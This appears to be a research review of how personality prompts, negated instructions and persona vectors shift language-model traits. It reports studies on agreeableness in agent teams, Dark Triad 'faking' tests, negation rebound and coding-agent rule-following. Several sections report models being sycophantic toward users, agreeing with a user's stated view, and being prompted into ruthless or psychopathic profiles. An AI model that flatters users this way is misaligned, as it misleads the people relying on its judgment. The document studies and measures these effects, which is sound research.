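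High prompts also produced less human-like off-target shifts than low ones. The average error rose from 0.34 with low prompts to 0.69 with high prompts in GPT-4o-mini, from 0.30 to 0.37 in DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 0.51 to 0.87 in Llama with conscientiousness excluded. The contrast was greatest for conscientiousness in GPT-4o-mini, where the error was 0.02 with the low prompt and 1.07 with the high one. Because the error is calculated by dividing by the change in the requested trait, small changes in that trait would inflate the errors for high prompts, but a check without the division found the same general pattern. Asking for more of a welcome trait may therefore still change a model, but in traits the prompt did not mention.

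HEXACO has no exact equivalent of neuroticism. Its emotionality scale includes anxiety, but also empathy and attachment to others. The low-emotionality prompt therefore described someone who worries little and feels "emotionally detached", which is only partly desirable in an assistant.

### Teams of agents

Questionnaires have a fixed top score, so saturation in the model is easy to confuse with the limit of the questionnaire. Behaviour offers another way to measure the effect of a prompt. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave all the models in a team the same personality, then had the team write code, develop research ideas or negotiate a price. The low-agreeableness prompt began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and continued with four similar adjectives. The high-agreeableness prompt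 put "very" before seven adjectives with the opposite meaning.

For the coding and research tasks, GPT-4o-mini labelled the parts of each message as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgements of a teammate's contribution. The main measure was the share of parts that were not acknowledgements, so a higher figure means the team spent less of its conversation accepting ideas. A judge from a different model family gave the same label for disagreement 94% of the time and for acknowledgement 90%.

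The table shows this measure for the coding task. The study also tested high and low levels of conscientiousness and openness, and the third column averages those four personas to estimate the effect of having any persona at all.

| Model | No persona | Average of four other personas | Very agreeable | Very disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 66% | 68% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 46% | 42% | 93% |
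| Grok-3 | 44% | 40% | 43% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Compared with no persona, the agreeable prompt made Claude's teams 9 percentage points more accepting and DeepSeek's teams 12 points less accepting. Both shifts almost disappear when the agreeable prompt is compared with the other personas, so they probably have little to do with agreeableness. In that comparison, the agreeable prompt changed the measure by at most 4 points in any model, while the disagreeable prompt raised it by 15 to 53 points.

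Keluskar and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to training. Developers reward models for being cooperative, so a prompt for more cooperation adds little, while a prompt for hostility pushes against the default. They conclude that personality prompts are mainly a way to make models adversarial rather than more cooperative.

Disagreement fits this explanation well. Without a persona, it made up at most 3% of what the teams did, so an agreeable prompt could hardly reduce it. The disagreeable prompt raised it to between 45 and 51% in three models. It rose only to 10% in DeepSeek, where the teams made more suggestions instead.

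Acknowledgement fits less well. It made up 56% of the communication in unprompted GPT-4o teams, which seems to leave plenty of room to rise. The practical limit must be lower than 100%, because someone has to propose ideas for the team to accept. But the study does not establish that limit, so it cannot show that GPT-4o had reached it.

Low conscientiousness and low openness should also oppose the default character, but neither significantly changed how many milestones the coding teams completed. With only five coding tasks, the experiment could have missed a real effect. DeepSeek's average fell from 10.7 to 6.8 under low conscientiousness, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4o's average fell only slightly, from 10.9 to 9.9. Opposing the default may therefore be necessary for a large shift but not sufficient.

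### Bargaining

The answer is different for the bargaining task than for the coding task, though both used the same prompts. A buyer and a seller exchanged offers until one accepted or the negotiation ended. The table shows how often they reached an agreement. The last column is for a milder low-agreeableness prompt, which described someone "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" who prefers efficiency to diplomacy.

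| Model | No persona | Very agreeable | Very disagreeable | Mild wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

The agreeable prompt raised GPT-4o's rate by 34 points and Claude's by 29, while the disagreeable prompt lowered them by 36 and 31. (The paper's summary across tasks gives Claude's baseline as 40%, which would make Claude's changes 20 and 40 points.) These models responded strongly to the agreeable prompt while bargaining, though they hardly responded to one while coding.

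Whether a model's agreeableness is saturated therefore depends on the task. Two copies of GPT-4o are already cooperative when they write code together, but they fail to agree in most cases when they bargain as buyer and seller, so an agreeable prompt has room to change the result. This still supports the default-character explanation, but the relevant default is the model's behavior in the particular task, which a questionnaire score may not predict.

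The disagreeable prompt still had a larger effect relative to how far the number of agreements could move in each direction. It removed nearly all the agreements, while the agreeable prompt produced 54% of the possible increase for GPT-4o and only 10% for DeepSeek. One reason may be that either party can prevent an agreement by holding out, whereas an agreeable buyer and seller still have to negotiate a price that suits them both.

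The disagreeable agents still bargained, so "very uncooperative" did more than tell the models not to agree. To test this, the researchers instructed some agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. GPT-4o agents with this instruction moved away from their opening offer in 63% of negotiations, compared with 90% for disagreeable agents and 95% for agents with no persona.

### Stronger words for the low end

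The mild prompt reverses the comparison for two of the three models, GPT-4o and Claude. It lowered agreement by 21 points for both, less than the agreeable prompt raised it. The wording mattered more in coding. The harsh adjectives raised GPT-4o's share of communication other than acknowledgements from 44 to 93%, while the mild prompt raised it only to about 52%. Grok-3 barely responded to the mild wording, but DeepSeek's share still rose from 68 to 89%.

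Keluskar and colleagues suggest that models may be reacting to the hostile tone of the adjectives as well as to the trait they describe. But the two low prompts also describe different people. Someone can be candid and sceptical without being cruel, so a model that followed each description perfectly would still behave worse under the harsh one. The experiment shows that the size of the asymmetry depends on the wording, but it cannot separate a reaction to hostile words from compliance with a more extreme request.

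The high and low prompts for the teams are levels 8 and 2 of Serapio-García and colleagues' nine-level scheme, one step from each end. If the nine levels are evenly spaced on a questionnaire scale from 1 to 5, level 2 corresponds to a score of 1.5 and level 8 to 4.5. A model that starts at 4.5 and follows both prompts perfectly would score 3 points lower under the low prompt and the same under the high one. The lack of change under the high prompt would not mean that the prompt had failed, since the model already matched the description.

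Graded prompts let researchers test this by measuring how far each score is from its target, instead of how far it moved. A rank correlation between levels and scores is not enough. If a model's scores rise steadily from 2.5 at level 1 to 5 at level 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model reached the highest target and missed the lowest by 1.5 points. The errors at levels 1 and 9 are therefore more useful for comparing the two ends than the order of the nine scores.

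The degree words may also have less effect than the scheme assumes. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to express emotions at different intensities. In open-ended answers, a simple prompt produced the intended emotion 74.6% of the time at medium intensity and 77.5% at high intensity. The researchers concluded that prompting works well but gives limited control over strength, whereas changing the model's internal activity allows finer adjustment. If personality prompts behave similarly, "a bit unkind" and "extremely unkind" may differ less in effect than their wording implies, and asking for slightly less of a trait could reduce it too much.

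### The Dark Triad

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on traits that are undesirable at high levels. They borrowed a method from research on personality tests, in which people try to make themselves look better or worse than they are.

The test, called TRAIT, describes about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait and offers four responses to each situation, two of which show the trait. The score is the share of situations in which the model picks one of those two. For the baseline, the researchers told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

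They then changed the situation without telling the model how to answer. In the "fake good" conditions, the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre, or a court was assessing whether it was ready to return to society. In the "fake bad" conditions, it was applying for a leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees, or a court was choosing between punishment and psychiatric treatment. For the Dark Triad, "fake good" is a negative induction and "fake bad" is a positive one.

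Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism under "fake good", particularly in the job condition. All seven also scored lower on psychopathy in that condition, although some had almost no room to drop. "Fake bad" raised most Machiavellianism and narcissism scores, but less consistently, and some psychopathy scores fell. The prompts therefore lowered scores more reliably than they raised them, even though scores had less room to fall. Resistance and a general advantage for negative prompts both predict this result, but saturation does not.

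A simpler explanation may be that a model chose the humane answers to try to get the job. An applicant to a treatment centre has an obvious reason to appear caring, but an employer that has to make painful cuts might want either a ruthless manager or a humane one.

Popa and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that told models outright to "project a ruthless strategic profile" for the leadership post. In most models, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points, so an inability to produce high scores cannot explain the weaker results of the first experiment.

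The explicit positive prompt raised these scores by more than 70 points, which is possible only from a baseline below 30%. Even a perfect negative prompt could therefore have lowered them by less than 30 points. This is the strongest result against the idea that lowering a trait is inherently easier than raising it. It does not show that positive prompts move scores through a larger share of the available range, because the second experiment had no explicit "fake good" condition for comparison.

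Baselines also mattered when models were compared on the same trait. Mistral Large 3 started with a relatively high psychopathy score, and both "fake good" conditions reduced it substantially. Models with scores near zero could not drop as much, however well they followed the prompt.

### Refusals and psychopathy

The explicit prompts also produced the clearest evidence of resistance. GPT-4.1 omitted 37.4 to 61.1% of answers, or had them filtered, mainly when the prompt told it to appear seriously impaired in court. Grok 4.3 omitted 7.5 to 20.9% in the same condition, and Qwen 2.5 omitted 12% on psychopathy. For most other models and conditions, the figure was below 3%.

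Among the answers GPT-4.1 gave, the increases in dark traits were some of the largest in the study. Whether the model looks compliant or resistant therefore depends on how the experimenter counts missing answers. Suppose a model has a baseline of 20%, answers 500 of 1,000 questions after the prompt, and chooses a dark response in 450 of them. If the experimenter ignores missing answers, its score is 90%, a rise of 70 points. If the experimenter counts every missing answer as a failure to show the trait, its score is 45%, a rise of 25 points.

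With this kind of resistance, the model or an external filter blocks some answers altogether and leaves the others fully in character. An average over the valid answers would therefore miss it. Counting refusals would reveal it, but would not identify a model that answers every question while toning down its character.

Prompts for psychopathy may provoke the second kind. Popa and colleagues report that TRAIT's developers had already found prompting of limited use for eliciting undesirable traits such as psychopathy. In the new experiment, explicit prompts raised psychopathy considerably in several models, but the results varied more than for the other two traits. Most baselines were close to zero, so the scores had room to rise, and the weaker responses must have another explanation.

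The wording of the prompts could explain the difference. A "ruthless strategic profile" is close to a definition of Machiavellianism, whereas psychopathy also involves impulsiveness and thrill-seeking, which a strategic person might avoid. The court prompt matches the dark traits even less well, because it specified severe psychological deficits, not manipulation or grandiosity. Its effect on all three traits may be smaller because the model was complying with a different request. A fair test of resistance would describe each dark trait directly, in words as specific as those used for its opposite.

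The IBM benchmark came closer to this because its prompts used statements written for each trait. Even there, positive prompts for narcissism and psychopathy moved Llama-3-8B through a smaller share of the available range than negative prompts for the four welcome traits did, which is consistent with some resistance to dark traits.

### When any persona changes the trait

Both explanations compare a prompted model with its default, but that default may no longer apply once the model adopts a persona. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai studied this in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) using sycophancy, which they measured as agreement with a user's opinion. They gave 13 small open models 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each persona responded to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. Each model also rated the personas'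 agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 in OLMo-3-7B. Among the other four models, Qwen-3-0.6B agreed with everything regardless of persona. In GPT-OSS-20B, more agreeable personas were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.48.

In the same nine models, however, the average persona was less sycophantic than the model without a persona. The table shows four of these models and two exceptions, with sycophancy scored from 0 to 1.

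| Model | No persona | Average across personas | Correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

Part of the drop may come from the choice of personas. Their average agreeableness score on the questionnaire was between 0.40 and 0.46 in these nine models, where 0.5 is the midpoint. An ordinary assistant is probably more agreeable than that, so the average persona would make the model less agreeable than its default, and that alone would reduce sycophancy.

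This cannot be the whole explanation for Llama. Shah and colleagues found that 99.3% of its personas were less sycophantic than the model without a persona (they call this range the truthful zone). These must include many of the most agreeable personas. A linear estimate from the published averages and correlation would give a persona with the highest possible agreeableness a sycophancy rate of about 0.24, well below the rate of 0.36 without a persona. Comparing only a very agreeable persona with no persona would therefore suggest that agreeableness reduces sycophancy, although more agreeable personas tend to be more sycophantic than less agreeable ones.

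The choice of baseline can also change how far a score can move in each direction. From a baseline of 0.36, Llama's sycophancy could fall by 0.36. From the average persona's 0.05, it could fall by only 0.05 but rise by 0.95. A prompt for low agreeableness could therefore appear to have a large effect against the first baseline and almost none against the second.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona gives the model a stable set of views, so it depends less on the user's. The scoring may also have made personas appear less sycophantic than they were. It relied on an automatic search for keywords and patterns that signal agreement, which might have missed some replies if personas expressed agreement in more colourful language than a plain assistant does. In either case, the no-persona baseline is a poor reference point for measuring resistance to a trait prompt.

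### Where saturation and resistance remain mixed

The hypothesis that negative prompts generally work better explains the fewest of these results. It doesn't fit the results for the explicit Dark Triad prompts, predicts the opposite of the small difference on the clinical scales, and doesn't explain why the same agreeable prompt worked in bargaining but not in coding. The model's default character explains all three, provided that the default includes what the model normally does in the particular task.

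Saturation explains the small effect of a prompt for a welcome trait better than resistance does, because training doesn't discourage a model from being kinder or more careful. The near-zero rise in Llama's conscientiousness and the absence of disagreement in agreeable coding teams fit this explanation. When a model has plenty of room to shift toward the prompted trait but refuses to answer, as GPT-4.1 often did in the explicit court condition, resistance is the better explanation.

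Results are hard to interpret when a model moves a long way towards an unwelcome trait but stops before the end of the scale. In the earlier invented example for agreeableness, the negative prompt changed the raw score much more than the positive prompt did, which would suggest saturation at the top. It also used a slightly smaller share of the available room, which would suggest resistance at the bottom. Both may be true, and we cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each contributes.

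A score that moves only partway could also mean that the model complied fully with a moderate request. This may have happened with Llama's low agreeableness in the HEXACO study, where the prompt described a stubborn person who holds grudges. The study doesn't specify what score such a person should get. Similarly, a smaller rise in psychopathy could come from resistance or from a prompt that described a different kind of ruthlessness.

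## Does "you are not X" work as well as naming the opposite?

A negation prompt such as "you are not extraverted" describes a smaller change than an opposite-pole prompt such as "you are introverted", so its effect should be smaller. It is unclear whether the negation itself also makes the model fall short of even that smaller change. A direct test would give one model both prompts for the same trait and compare each score with its own target. None of the persona experiments described so far does this, and published comparisons are hard to find. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on forbidden words, true-or-false questions, rules for coding agents and orders not to flatter the user.

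Existing persona data cannot show whether negating a trait works as well as naming its opposite, because low-trait prompts often do both. The low-extraversion prompt that Fitz and colleagues used has nine adjectives. Four (introverted, silent, timid and gloomy) name the low end directly, and five (unfriendly, unassertive, inactive, unenergetic and unadventurous) add a negative prefix to a word for the high end. A single score for the whole prompt does not show which adjectives produced it.

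### Why a denial might backfire

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. One explanation is that a person has to keep the bear in mind to check that they are not thinking about it.

A similar effect could arise in a language model from the way it predicts text. Once a word has appeared in a prompt, that word and related ones often become more likely to appear later. "You are not extraverted" therefore introduces "extraverted" and its associations, such as parties and talking, and relies on "not" to reverse their effect. "You are quiet and reserved" describes the opposite trait without relying on a negation. If "not" has only a weak effect, or one that fades over a long conversation, the negation prompt could do very little or even strengthen the trait.

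Opposite-pole prompts may not escape the problem entirely. "Quiet" and "talkative" occur in similar contexts, so either word could make the other more likely.

### The white bear study

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for rebound in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts contains a topic and a forbidden word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of distractor text. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep" and the distractor text is about cows and pigs. The researchers measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token, without having the models write a reply.

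They expected the instruction to have worn off after the longest distractors, so they used the longest 5% as the baseline. Rebound at a given distractor length is then

Δ = log₂ *p*(forbidden word at this length) − average log₂ *p*(forbidden word at the longest lengths)

The table gives the average rebound in bits for four of the models, taken over all lengths with negative values counted as zero. A rebound of one bit means the word is twice as probable as at the baseline. "Related text" stays on the topic without using the word, "filler" is grammatical but has little content, and "repetition" restates the surrounding text.

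| Model | Related text | Filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

For Llama with related text, 2.83 bits means the forbidden word was about seven times as probable as at baseline. Mann and colleagues conclude that related text causes the most rebound and repetition the least. That holds for Llama, but Bloom and Qwen3 rebounded as much with repetition as with related text. Model size did not predict rebound, since one of the smallest models had some of the highest values and GPT-OSS-20B had almost no rebound.

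These figures are weaker evidence of backfiring than they look, because both sides of the comparison contain the prohibition. A positive Δ shows that the word is more probable soon after the prompt mentions it than several hundred tokens later. "Do mention sheep" would probably produce the same pattern. It is also hard to see how rebound could grow with longer distractors, as the abstract claims, because the baseline makes Δ average zero at the longest lengths. In the detailed results, rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors for every model and type of text, except repetition in GPT-OSS-20B.

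Mann and colleagues also defined a suppression score, which compares the prompt containing the prohibition with a neutral one that omits it. This score addresses the question more directly than Δ, but their main figure and their table of model results use Δ. The score also can't separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of mentioning sheep, because the neutral prompt omits both. Separating them would take a third prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them.

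A second experiment measured how sharply models distinguish neutral from negative statements about the same concept. Llama-3-8B-Instruct separated them by 11.3 bits and Qwen3-14B by 6.5. Rebound tended to last longer in models that distinguished them more sharply, but the correlation was only about 0.44, which could easily be chance if it is based on nine models.

To find the source of the effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers then switched off its attention heads one at a time and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and this model has more than 1,000 of them in 32 layers. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely and 44% had little effect. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The early layers mostly suppressed the word,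 while the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. The prohibition therefore seems to have some of its intended effect, which other parts of the model partly undo.

### A prohibition against a proper baseline

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 sentences, such as "The capital of France is", with one word. Rana tested each sentence with and without an instruction not to use the obvious answer.

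Rana calls the word's probability without the prohibition *P*₀ and fits the chance of a violation as

*p*(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 *P*₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula gives a 5% chance of violation for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. The observed rates are similar, at 5% when *P*₀ was below 0.2 and 44% when it was at least 0.8.

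The prohibition had the largest effect on the prompts where it was violated most often. Rana's group averages, weighted by the number of prompts in each group, show that it lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 when *P*₀ was at least 0.8. When *P*₀ was below 0.2, it made almost no difference on average (an increase of less than 0.01). Because of this baseline problem, prohibitions look weakest against strong habits when we count violations, but strongest when we measure the change in probability.

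The prohibition backfired in about 16% of prompts, making the forbidden word more probable. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and 13% of those where it complied. In another 40% of the prompts where it broke the rule, the prohibition clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough to change the outcome.

Rana also tested a popular explanation for the failures, that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "do not". It did so in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this pattern cannot explain why some prompts fail. Successes and failures differed only in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28. There, the feed-forward networks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) pushed the output more strongly towards the forbidden word in failures.

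Mann and colleagues found the main amplifiers in much earlier layers, the middle layers of a different model, so the two studies do not point to a single mechanism. Rana's results also come from one small model, although the current version of the paper corrects several errors in the first version and reports new runs of every experiment.

### From a forbidden word to a denied trait

Forbidding a word is different from denying a trait. A model told not to write "sheep" fails if it writes the word once, but a model told it is not extraverted can say "I'm not very extraverted" and still follow the persona. A trait shows in many choices of words and actions, most of which the prompt never mentions, so priming the word "extraverted" could leave those choices unchanged. It could also influence all of them slightly, which neither study would detect because both measured only the forbidden word.

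Denying a trait also leaves a model more alternatives than forbidding a word, so in this respect it should be easier. A model told it is not extraverted can be reserved or middling in many ordinary ways, while a model told not to say "Paris" may face a question with no other good answer. But a persona may have to last for a whole conversation, and Rana's prohibition only had to hold for one word.

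If denied traits do behave like forbidden words, a negation prompt should most reduce the traits a model strongly shows by default, but more of those traits should also remain. For example, "You are not agreeable" would make the model noticeably less agreeable, with many lapses, while "You are not neurotic" would change very little because an assistant already seldom sounds neurotic.

### Do models understand "not"?

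A negation prompt can also fail because the model misunderstands the sentence. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, trace this problem to Kassner and Schütze, who found in 2020 that language models often failed to distinguish a statement from its negation when filling in a missing word. On some later tests, larger models did worse than smaller ones. Researchers then found that this trend depended on the model family and the prompt. With stronger model families or prompts, accuracy either rose as models grew or fell and then recovered.

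Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, report that models still often miss the change in meaning when a question contains a negation. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried to improve how models handle negation with short additions to the prompt. Some were warnings, such as an instruction to pay attention to words like "not" and "never", and others were personas, including "You are an expert in analysing negations in sentences." They had models judge about 90,000 statements of common knowledge, many of them negated, as true or false.

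The best additions raised overall accuracy by at most 3.17 percentage points, from 57.77 to 60.94% in IBM's Granite 3.0 2B. On one difficult kind of negated sentence, the warning about negation words raised the same model's accuracy from 7 to 32%. Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate model in the comparison, improved from 66.9 to 68.6% with a warning, but the two expert personas, which told it that it was good at negation, lowered its accuracy to between 64 and 65%. Larger models usually did better, and the older models, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5, scored close to 50%, no better than guessing.

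These models are small or old, and judging a statement is a different task from following an instruction. Rana's model usually lowered the probability of a forbidden word, which suggests that it processed the prohibition even when it still produced the word.

### The same rule, worded both ways

Researchers have compared positive and negative wordings of the same rule about conduct. Because both wordings call for the same behavior, these experiments avoid the main difficulty in comparing "not extraverted" with "introverted", which is that the two descriptions don't mean the same thing.

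Zhan and colleagues asked up to 13 models for short answers of exactly *N* words. The table shows the share of answers that complied, across the 11 models in their main analysis.

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly *N* words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than *N* words." | 40.8% |
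| "Do not use more or fewer than *N* words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*." | 28.9% |

The best and third-best wordings are both negative, so negation alone does not explain these results. The three best wordings all contain the phrase "exactly *N* words", while the other three describe what the answer must not be. This difference resembles the one between naming a trait the model should have and naming one it should lack.

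But word order had a large effect too. In a follow-up with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the plain positive instruction and 36.7% for a positive sentence that put the number at the end, close to the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. People had little trouble with any of these sentences. Five annotators judged whether each one required exactly *N* words, and they answered yes at least 90% of the time for every wording.

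In another of their tests, the models showed the reverse of rebound, becoming less likely to use a word when the instruction asking for it was phrased negatively. They had to use a given keyword exactly once, and compliance fell from 77% with a positive instruction to 55% with a direct negation and 44% with an "avoid" wording. The models omitted the keyword more often rather than overusing it. In an analysis that included one more model, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 23% to 59% with the "avoid" wording.

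Which wording worked best also depended on the task. When the models had to produce JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% compliance compared with 13.1% for the positive wording.

Coding agents, which edit software with little supervision, provide a more practical test. Developers often give them standing rules in a file such as AGENTS.md. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to this file for 86 programming tasks. They told the agent either to add a marker comment to every Python function it added or changed (the positive version) or never to add or change a function without the comment (the negative version).

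Claude Sonnet 5 followed the positive rule in 71.6% of sessions and the negative one in 17.3%. Claude Opus 5 followed them in 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two open models rarely followed either version. Sonnet followed a conditional version ("If you add or modify a Python function...") in 35.6% of sessions and Opus in 64.2%, both below their rates for the positive rule, so negation is not the only wording that reduces compliance.

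Tsuchida and colleagues caution that they tested only one sentence of each kind. The negative sentence uses a double negative ("never ... without"), which is harder to read than "do not flatter the user". Still, the 54-point gap is large enough that developers using Sonnet 5 should test both wordings of an important rule.

### "Do not be sycophantic"

Telling a model not to show a trait has had less predictable effects. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. Each prompt contained both sides and labelled one as the user's. They swapped the labels and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the user's side. They measured this shift in logits, a logarithmic unit in which zero means no favouritism.

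Qwen2.5-7B favoured the user by 16.1 logits by default and by more than 11 under every instruction tested. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 9.3 logits by default, but when told not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it favoured the other side by 5.9 logits.

The prohibition thus moved GPT-4.1 by about 15 logits, more than any other instruction. The model went past neutrality to the opposite of favouritism, much as a listener may take "she is not friendly" to mean that she is hostile. Negating a personality trait in a prompt could overshoot in the same way, so that "you are not agreeable" makes a model more disagreeable than the words require.

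Two other instructions asked the models to ignore who the user was, or to estimate what they would have answered without knowing. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 logits. In a separate test of decisions about people of different races and genders, the researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt omitted those details. Telling GPT-4.1 not to discriminate increased the average gap from 3.9 to 4.9 logits, and asking it to estimate its answer without the details increased it to 9.2. The second request gave the model a task instead of a prohibition and did worse, so replacing "don't" with something to do doesn't always help.

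*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested a similar prohibition on six models, using debate questions followed by a hint about the user's view. The instruction was "Do not be sycophantic", plus an order not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This instruction reduced but did not eliminate sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and increased it in some other models, including Llama 4 Scout. It helped least when the user sounded certain, which was when the models were most sycophantic.

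A longer prompt worked much better. It gave the models ten worked examples and had them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score for confident users fell from 1.40 to 0.02, on a logarithmic scale where 1 means the model is ten times as likely to give an answer when the user favours it as when the user opposes it. This prompt also began with "Do not be sycophantic", so the result suggests that a prohibition works better with a procedure for following it, not that positive wording works better.

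### The advice to avoid "don't"

Many prompt-writing guides recommend telling the model what to do rather than what to avoid. *Negative Prompts Are Code Smells* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post for developers, gives a strong version of this advice. It argues that a model has to represent a forbidden subject before it can suppress it, that suppression is the step that fails, and that larger models do not solve the problem.

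The experiments support parts of this. Naming a forbidden word sometimes made it more likely, and positive wording worked better for exact word counts and for the coding rule. But suppression usually worked to some extent in Rana's experiment, and negative wording did better on the JSON task. Claude Opus 5's small gap also casts doubt on the idea that the problem stays the same as models improve.

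The advice to rewrite a prohibition as a positive instruction is less well tested. Rana suggests replacing "do not say Paris" with "use only general geographic terms", and Mann and colleagues suggest telling a model to focus on something else, but neither study tried it. A good rewrite also usually adds information. "Name the main weakness of the draft before anything else" is much more specific than "do not flatter the user", so if it works better, the reason may be its specificity rather than its positive wording. A fair comparison would include an equally specific prohibition, such as "do not praise the draft before naming its main weakness".

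### Have recent models outgrown the problem?

A developer could reply that current models follow negations well enough for the wording to matter little. The best evidence is the comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because both ran in the same software on the same tasks and the more capable model was far less sensitive to wording. GPT-OSS-20B's lack of rebound also supports this view. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) supports it too, suggesting that prompts alone bring more capable models close to the lowest sycophancy they could achieve, while gaps in knowledge limit weaker models.

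Results from robotics suggest that training can remove the weakness. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), robot-control models trained only on positive commands failed at most negated requests, such as putting the clothes in the basket "but not the socks". In simulation, one model succeeded no more than 12% of the time on any negated task. A training method aimed at negation raised the overall success rate to about 88% without any demonstrations of negated commands. These models control robots, not conversations, but their failures clearly came from their training rather than a basic inability to process "not".

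The evidence for chat models is less reassuring. Opus 5 still complied 7 points less often with the negative rule. That difference was not significant, but a test on 86 tasks does not show that the true difference is zero. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of 11 models with the plain positive instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except *N*", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Strong models can therefore still be sensitive to particular wordings.

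Better understanding of negation would also not make the two kinds of persona prompt interchangeable. A model that interprets "you are not extraverted" precisely could score near the middle of the scale, so the gap in scores between negation prompts and opposite-pole prompts could grow as models improve.

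## Is the absence of a trait the reverse of its presence inside the model?

Some experiments directly change a model's parameters or its activations (the numbers each layer produces as the model reads and writes) instead of asking for a persona. Their results suggest that the two ends of a trait are roughly opposite directions, but that removing one end does not reliably produce the other. If extraversion corresponded to a single line through the space of possible activations, with boisterous replies at one end and withdrawn ones at the other, suppressing the trait would be the mirror image of inducing it. Any difference between positive and negative prompts would then have to come from their wording or from where the model starts on the line.

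### Making a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the direction that corresponds to a trait. From a short description of the trait, a language model writes prompts that promote it and prompts that suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the researchers average its activations over each set of answers and subtract:

*v* = average when the model shows the trait − average when it does not

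They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations while it writes:

new activation = old activation + α*v*

A positive α should strengthen the trait, and a negative α should weaken it.

This procedure assumes a mirror image rather than testing for one, because swapping the two averages always gives exactly −*v*. It also leaves out the model's default. If *d* is the average activation with no persona prompt, then

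*v* = (promoted − *d*) + (*d* − suppressed)

An ordinary assistant is probably already close to the suppressed average for evil, one of the traits in the Anthropic study. If so, nearly all of *v* represents the change from normal to evil, and subtracting all of it pushes the model well past anything a suppressing prompt produced. Adding *v* would overshoot in the same way for a trait that assistants show by default, such as kindness.

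Anthropic tested whether prompts move a model along these vectors, using system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Before the model began its reply, activation along a trait's vector was already higher when the reply went on to show that trait. Prompts and vectors therefore seem to act on related parts of the model. The result is less informative about suppression, at least for evil, because an unprompted model probably shows evil too rarely for a discouraging prompt to reduce it much.

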